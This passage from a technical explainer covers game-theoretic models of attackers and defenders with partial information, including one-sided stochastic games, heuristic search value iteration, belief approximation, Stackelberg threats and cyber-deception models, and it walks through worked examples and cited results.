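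The largest improvements Kouam and Rass report come from planning rather than secrecy. On Unguard, five well-chosen protections cut the attacker's success to 0.09, compared with 0.275 for a defender who guards the shortest path. On the MiR100, the figures are 0.025 and 0.167.

A defence designed for a known distribution of the attacker's beliefs provably never does worse on average than the guarantee against an informed attacker, because in a zero-sum game the attacker cannot gain by misjudging the defence. This no longer holds if the defender is wrong about the distribution, because the defender may then have protected the wrong places.

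Their attackers also do not learn along the way. In the six-node example, a blind attacker who gets past D safely should raise the probability that E is protected from 1/4 to 1/3, since the defender has protected exactly one node. The model keeps it at 1/4, which gives the long route a value of 0.197 instead of 0.175. The difference doesn't change the attacker's choice here, but it might on a larger graph, where a blind attacker passes many nodes and could change route at each one.

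## What changes when the defender chooses a strategy with the attacker's belief in mind?

So far, every attacker has responded to a defender with a fixed strategy. A defender who expects this response can choose a strategy that makes it less effective. The problem then becomes circular, because the attacker needs to know the defender's strategy to update its belief, and the defender needs to know what the attacker will believe to choose a strategy.

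### Equal coverage, unequal results

The guard in our example is at the gate two thirds of the time in the long run. This is true of any rota in which the guard's chance of returning is twice the chance of leaving. The table compares three such rotas. In the last, the defender draws the guard's position each period independently of where the guard was before.

| Rota | Chance of leaving | Chance of returning | Attacker's best policy | Attacker's value |
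|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves half as often | 0.1 | 0.2 | look once | 0.67 |
| Original | 0.2 | 0.4 | look up to twice | 0.71 |
| Redrawn each period | 0.33 | 0.67 | look until the light is off, then strike | 2.22 |

The first look gives the attacker 0.67 against all three rotas, because the attacker's belief starts at 2/3 and is predicted to stay there. The rotas differ only after the light has been on. If the guard's position is redrawn at random every period, the guard is then as likely to be away next period as before. Each look therefore gives the attacker the same 0.67, and the value v solves v = 0.67 + 0.7v. A guard who moves half as often is still there with probability 0.8, and a second look would lower the attacker's payoff by 0.4. Redrawing the guard's position every period triples the attacker's payoff here.

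The ranking of the three guards depends on how fast the attacker can act. Suppose a strike lands one period after the decision to strike. When the light is off, the attacker's belief still falls to 2/9, but the guard may return before the strike lands. The strike is worth 2.9 to the attacker against the slow guard, 0.2 against the original one and −3.3 against the redrawn one. The light is off only 30% of the time, so no look is worth its penalty of 1, and the attacker's value falls to 0 against all three guards. If the penalty were 0.5, the attacker's value would be 0.37 against the slow guard and 0 against the other two, so the slow guard would be the worst for the defender.

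### A defender who controls the evidence

Suppose the defender sees the guard and also controls the light. The attacker's best policy against the original light is worth 0.71. If the defender turns the light off whenever the guard is at the gate and on whenever the guard is away, the same policy averages −9.3. An attacker who learns of this reverses how they interpret the light, knows the guard's position exactly after each look, and gets 5.67. The defender's best reply is then to reverse the light again, and so on.

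The cycle ends when the light carries no information, for example because the defender sets it by tossing a coin. The attacker's value at a belief p is then the larger of 10 − 20p and 0, which is 0 at the starting belief. The defender can always keep the attacker from getting more than this by using the coin, and the attacker can always get this much by striking or leaving at once.

This resting point is an equilibrium in which each player's strategy is the best one given the beliefs, and the beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule. *Strategic Concealment of Environment Representations in Competitive Games* (2025) defines equilibrium this way for an attacker who has a hidden type and takes into account what the defender will infer. Kouam and Rass avoid the circular dependence between strategies and beliefs by drawing the attacker's belief from a fixed distribution that does not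 depend on the defence chosen, so the belief may not match the defence.

### A game in which only one player is blind

The light game is a one-sided partially observable stochastic game. Hammar and Alpcan define such a game by its hidden states, each player's actions, the observations, the probabilities of the next state and observation, a payoff for each combination of state and actions, a discount factor and a starting belief. Both players act at the same time in each period. The informed player sees the state, while the blind player receives only an observation. The game is zero-sum, so the blind player maximises the same total that the informed player minimises.

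The informed player also sees everything the blind player does and observes. Zheng, Jung and Lin (2021), in *The Stackelberg Equilibrium for One-sided Zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, explain why this matters. The blind player's history is part of the informed player's history, so the informed player can compute the same belief. Both players then agree on the belief, and it can serve as the state of the game. Its value satisfies the Shapley equation, the counterpart of the Bellman equation for two opposed players:

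V(b) = max over μ₁ of min over μ₂ of [ r(b, μ₁, μ₂) + γ × Σ_{a,o} μ₁(a) × P(o | b, a, μ₂) × V(U(b, a, μ₂, o)) ].

Here μ₁ gives the probability of each of the blind player's actions, μ₂ gives the probability of each of the informed player's actions in each hidden state, and r is the expected payoff this period. U is the new belief, computed by the usual update with μ₂ in place of the fixed strategy.

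Because μ₂ appears in the belief update, the informed player's choice affects both the current payoff and what the blind player will believe next. Zheng and colleagues study this tradeoff in a version of the game where each player sees the other's action after every period. An informed player who always takes the best immediate action in each state soon reveals the state. In their solution, the informed player gives up some immediate payoff to protect the information for later.

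Alpha vectors can still represent the value function in this game. Horák and Bošanský (2016) prove this for a pursuer who cannot see the evader in *Dynamic Programming for One-Sided Partially Observable Pursuit-Evasion Games*. For any fixed strategy of the blind player, the informed player knows the state, so the best reply has a definite payoff in each state, and the belief only weights these payoffs. The payoff of each strategy is therefore linear in the belief. The blind player chooses the best strategy for each belief, which makes the value function convex, as in a POMDP.

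An alpha vector now lists worst-case payoffs. The plan "watch once, then strike if the light is off" had the vector (−0.4, 2.8) against the original light. Against a defender who operates the light, the vector is (−9, −5), because the defender turns the light off exactly when the guard is at the gate.

The blind player may also need to randomise, which a player facing a fixed strategy never needs to do. Horák and Bošanský give an example with three places, where the pursuer catches the evader by choosing the same place. An evader who saw each choice before moving would never be caught. If both move at once and the pursuer chooses each place with equal probability, the evader is caught with probability 1/3 in the first round, whatever the evader does. A single alpha vector describes this strategy, although the number of deterministic plans it mixes grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

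### Which player is blind?

In most published games, the defender is the player with limited information. Horák and Bošanský reason that defenders rarely know what information leaks to an attacker, so they should prepare for one who sees everything. In a zero-sum game, the payoff this guarantees the defender also holds against any less informed attacker.

The mathematics is the same whether the attacker or the defender is blind, since we can change the sign of the payoffs and swap the players' names. But when the attacker is blind, the guarantee applies to the attacker, and the computed value is the best the defender could hope for with perfect information. A real defender may not know when the attacker is watching or what the attacker saw, and so can do no better than this value and may do worse.

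Horák's *Scalable Algorithms for Solving Stochastic Games with Limited Partial Observability* studies a case where this assumption does little harm. An attacker breaks into a network with three layers, and the most valuable machines are in the third. The attacker always knows which layer they have reached but not whether the defender has detected them. The defender detects the attacker with probability 0.2 at each break-in to a deeper layer and 0.1 at each theft of data. Before detection, the defender has no decision to make, so modelling the defender as fully informed gives them no extra power. After detection, the defender can study the attacker's traces and either block the attacker, which throws them out, or engage, which lets them stay but feeds them false data.

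The defender's losses in the third layer are below. A negative loss is a gain, here from evidence about the attacker.

| Attacker's action | Not detected | Detected, defender engages | Detected, defender blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal data | 45 | −2 | 0 |
| Destroy equipment, which also ends the intrusion | 75 | 75 | 0 |

A defender who always blocks has an expected loss of 429 with a discount factor of 0.95. Against this defender, an attacker who is still in the network after a theft knows that the defender had not detected them before it, so the probability that they have been detected is never more than the 0.1 added by the latest theft.

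By contrast, a defender who always engages never reassures the attacker, so after three break-ins and ten thefts the attacker's belief that it has been detected reaches 0.82. The attacker then expects the stolen data to be worthless and destroys equipment instead, which engaging cannot prevent.

The best strategy mixes the two and has an expected loss of 282, about a third less than always blocking. Under this strategy, the attacker's belief settles at 0.4968, where stealing data still seems worthwhile. Each theft raises the belief, and each period without a block lowers it. Using the belief update, we find that if the attacker keeps stealing, these effects cancel when the defender blocks a detected attacker in about one period in five. This fits Horák's simulation, in which the defender waited 4.6 periods on average between detecting the attacker and blocking them.

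The defender engages less often when the attacker is more suspicious, and more often in the third layer, where the attacker has more to gain by staying. The losses and detection rates come from discussions with an expert, so the size of the improvement is only as reliable as those estimates.

### Heuristic search with an opponent

Because the value function is convex, the point-based methods for POMDPs can be adapted to games. *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Horák, Bošanský and Pěchouček, 2017) adapts HSVI, which narrows the gap between an upper and a lower bound on the value.

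The lower bound starts from the value a blind player gets by acting at random against the best reply. The upper bound starts from the value of the game when both players see the state. To update a bound at a belief, the program substitutes the bound for V on the right-hand side of the Shapley equation and solves the resulting one-period game by linear programming.

In the light game, the lower and upper bounds at the starting belief of 2/3 begin at −2.2 and 6.67. One update raises the lower bound to 0 because the attacker can leave. For the upper bound, the defender does best by making the light uninformative, which keeps the attacker's belief at 2/3. The upper bound then falls to 0 in seven updates, as it did with the broken light.

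This example is easy because the search never leaves one belief. In a POMDP, an action and an observation lead to one next belief, but in a game the next belief also depends on the informed player's strategy. If the defender operates the light, the attacker's belief after seeing it off can be anything from 0 to 1. The search might close the gap at one belief, but a slight change in the defender's strategy can then lead to a neighbouring belief where the search has never updated the bounds.

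Horák and colleagues guarantee that the search reaches the requested precision by demanding more precision than necessary at every belief it visits. The value function can change only at a limited rate, so the result is also precise enough at all beliefs within some distance R. Each trial therefore settles a ball of beliefs. Only finitely many such balls fit into the belief space, so the search always finishes, although the number of balls can be enormous.

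In their experiments, they scaled payoffs so that each game's value was between 0 and 100 or between −100 and 0, and they usually stopped when the gap at the starting belief was at most 1.

| Game | Hidden defender or attacker | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two pursuers on a grid of 3 × 3 squares | evader hidden | 9 seconds |
| Two pursuers on a grid of 3 × 6 squares | evader hidden | 3.5 hours |
| Three guards in two checkpoint zones, 4,656 states | intruder hidden | 27 minutes |
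| Two guards in two checkpoint zones, 964 states | intruder hidden | 3.5 hours |
| Patrol of 7 to 15 targets, attacks last 3 periods | attack hidden | under 12 minutes |
| Patrol of 13 targets, attacks last 4 periods | attack hidden | 60% solved within 10 hours |

The number of states did not reliably predict how long a game took to solve. The checkpoint game with 964 states took much longer than the one with 4,656 because a single guard in the first zone is harder to coordinate with the rest.

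As in a POMDP, the blind player can follow the computed plan without updating a belief. The plan's payoff is a worst case over all the opponent's strategies, so the guarantee holds even if the opponent does not play the equilibrium strategy. An attacker who relies on the belief alone has no such guarantee, as in the case of the attacker who trusted the original light.

### Using fewer beliefs

The belief still needs one number for each hidden state. *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Horák, Bošanský and colleagues, 2019) studies an intruder who spreads through a network while the defender moves a honeypot, a decoy that detects the intruder and raises the cost of the attack. The hidden state is the set of machines the intruder controls. With 20 machines, there are 262,145 states. The paper's method keeps only 20 numbers, the probability that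 the intruder controls each machine.

Many different beliefs share the same 20 numbers. For example, if the intruder controls each of two machines with probability one half, it might always control both or neither, or always exactly one. The method lets the informed opponent pick whichever of these beliefs is worst for the blind player, so the computed value is never above the true one. On games small enough to compare, the method lost less than 1% of the value and was orders of magnitude faster.

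Hammar and Alpcan use a grid instead. Their method, Shapley iteration with aggregated beliefs (SAB), works like the grid method for POMDPs and usually maps each next belief to the nearest representative belief. But at each representative belief, it solves the Shapley equation for a single period by linear programming, instead of choosing one player's best action. The error bound for nearest-point mapping and the convergence as a regular grid gets finer both still hold.

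They compared SAB with HSVI on three kinds of game, each in four sizes, with a discount factor of 0.99. In the stopping game, a defender sees security alerts and decides when to restore a network. In the pursuit game, a pursuer searches one square per period and, if the evader is there, catches it half the time. In the patrolling game, an attacker has to stay undetected at a target for three periods. The table gives the average time each method took to bring the largest error down to 10.

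| Game | SAB | HSVI |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | 6.9 seconds | 10.6 seconds |
| Pursuit | 35.3 seconds | 153.9 seconds |
| Patrolling | 55.8 seconds | 321.9 seconds |
| Average | 32.6 seconds | 162.1 seconds |

SAB took about a fifth of the time on average. But an error of 10 is large in some of these games. In the smallest stopping game, it exceeds the whole range of the value function, which runs from about −24 to −16. HSVI was slower but eventually reached slightly lower errors, so Hammar and Alpcan recommend it when accuracy matters more than time. The games were small, with only 12 hidden states in the largest pursuit game.

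Hammar and Alpcan then ran SAB on a stopping game with 500 components and 10,000 possible observations, which HSVI could not handle. The hidden state is the number of compromised components, from 0 to 500. A regular grid of beliefs with probabilities in multiples of 0.1 would have about 3 × 10²⁰ points. They instead used 100 representative beliefs, each of which puts all its probability on 0 or 1 compromised components, because the defender is mostly uncertain about whether an intrusion has begun.

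Nobody can compute the exact value of this game, so the evaluation uses exploitability, the total amount the two players could gain by switching to better replies. SAB reached low exploitability faster than neural fictitious self-play, in which neural networks learn by playing against each other. A learning program found the replies and may have missed better ones, so the true exploitability could be higher. The grid also gives little information about a defender who has let an intrusion spread, because under the distance used in the smaller experiments, a defender who is certain that 400 components are compromised is equally far from all 100 representatives.

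### Threats in games that are not zero-sum

In a zero-sum game, whatever hurts the attacker helps the defender. A thief who smashes a car window to steal a radio gains much less than the owner loses, and prosecuting the thief may be worth nothing to the owner. When a game is not zero-sum, the defender may want to make threats.

Vorobeychik and Singh (2012) originally claimed that a defender who commits to a strategy never needs one that depends on more than the current state. *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games (Corrected Version)* marks this theorem as false and gives a counterexample by Vincent Conitzer, restated here with the thief. On the first day, the thief can steal a radio, in which case the thief gains a tiny amount and the owner loses a huge amount M. On the second day, the owner can prosecute, in which case the thief loses M and the owner loses nothing.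 After that, nothing more happens.

If the owner's strategy depends only on what day it is, the chance of prosecution is the same whether or not there was a theft, so the thief steals the radio. An owner who prosecutes only after a theft deters it and loses nothing. Since M can be as large as we like, the best strategy without memory can be arbitrarily bad.

The theorem still holds for zero-sum games, where the owner would want to prosecute anyway, and for games in which both players have the same payoffs. Adding "there was a theft yesterday" to the state would fix this example. But in general, the best strategy may depend on the entire history and have no finite description. Vorobeychik and Singh therefore compute the best strategy among those that depend only on the current state. They also give a faster approximation that limits the defender to a finite list of probabilities.

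A defender who does not know what the attacker wants cannot write down the attacker's payoffs. In *Worst-Case Analysis for a Leader-follower Partially Observable Stochastic Game*, Chang and White (2019) have the defender predict the most damaging reply to each of their actions, given what they know. This turns the game into a problem with one decision-maker, but the value function may no longer be convex.

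The defender's predicted worst-case payoff need not be convex in the belief. Suppose one attack makes the defender lose 10 if the hidden state is A and nothing if it is B, and another does the reverse. If p is the believed probability that the state is A, the predicted worst-case loss is the larger of 10p and 10(1 − p). The payoff is therefore −10 at p = 0 and p = 1 but −5 at p = 1/2, whereas a convex function cannot be higher in the middle than at both ends. An attacker who knows the state would always choose the more damaging attack, so the defender would lose 10 whatever the belief. The predicted worst case is thus milder than the one in a one-sided game, and it gives no guarantee against a fully informed attacker.

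Chang and White instead compute a lower bound on the defender's value. They illustrate the method with a factory that produces liquid egg and faces an intruder who wants to add a toxin.

### Beliefs about beliefs

One-sided games assume that the informed player can track the other player's belief. The defender of a real gate often cannot see the thief, let alone know whether the thief looked at the light, so the defender needs a belief about what the thief believes. If the defender's actions depend on that belief, the thief needs a belief about it in turn, and this continues without a natural end.

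Chang and White point out that players with different private observations reach different beliefs, so no single belief can serve as the state of the game. This is why the conversion that works for POMDPs fails here. *ε-Optimally Solving Zero-Sum POSGs* (2024) describes this as the difficulty of finding common ground for splitting the game into smaller games.

One way to avoid this problem is to limit what the players can keep private. If all actions and observations are public, both players can compute the same beliefs. Horák's thesis extends heuristic search to games in which both players have only partial information but neither can use private information to refine a belief about the other. *HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues, 2022) extends heuristic search to zero-sum games without that restriction.

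Another way is to cut the chain off at a fixed depth. Shinde and Doshi (2024), in *Modeling Cognitive Biases in Decision-Theoretic Planning for Active Cyber Deception*, use a model in which a player at each level assumes the opponent reasons one level lower. Their attacker models a simple defender, and a more sophisticated defender models that attacker's belief and tries to steer it.

In their introductory example, a computer is either a critical system or a decoy, and the defender is either active or passive. An active defender protects only critical systems, and a passive one never does anything. All four combinations are equally likely. The attacker sees that the computer is a decoy and that the defender does nothing. Both kinds of defender would do nothing here, so a rational attacker still considers them equally likely. An attacker who ignores the type of computer reasons that an active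 defender does nothing only half the time, and so becomes overconfident, putting the probability of a passive defender at 2/3.

In simulations, Shinde and Doshi's defender deliberately caused mistakes of this kind to keep attackers busy for longer and learn what they were after. The approach depends on guessing the attacker's level of reasoning correctly. An attacker who reasons one step further than expected will see through the deception, as the attacker at the gate did by learning to read the light backwards.

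The general problem is much harder than solving a POMDP. *Competition Adds Complexity* (Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2007) proves that deciding whether a player has a good enough strategy in a partially observable game between opposing players is complete for NEXP^NP. NEXP contains the problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and NEXP^NP also lets the algorithm get the answer to any NP question in a single step. When the players share the same payoffs, the problem is complete for NEXP.

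No polynomial-time algorithm can solve these games in every case, because NEXP has been proved to contain problems outside P. The same conclusion for POMDPs depends on the unproved assumption that P differs from PSPACE.

The difficulty appears even in tiny games. With two actions and two observations, each player has 32,768 deterministic plans for four periods, and a table of payoffs for every pair of plans has about a billion entries. For five periods, the table has more than 10¹⁸. Horák notes that the original dynamic programming method for these games, which discards useless plans, could handle only about four periods even in a trivial game. One-sided games avoid this growth in pairs of plans, but they include every POMDP as the special case in which the informed player has only one action, so solving them is at least PSPACE-hard.
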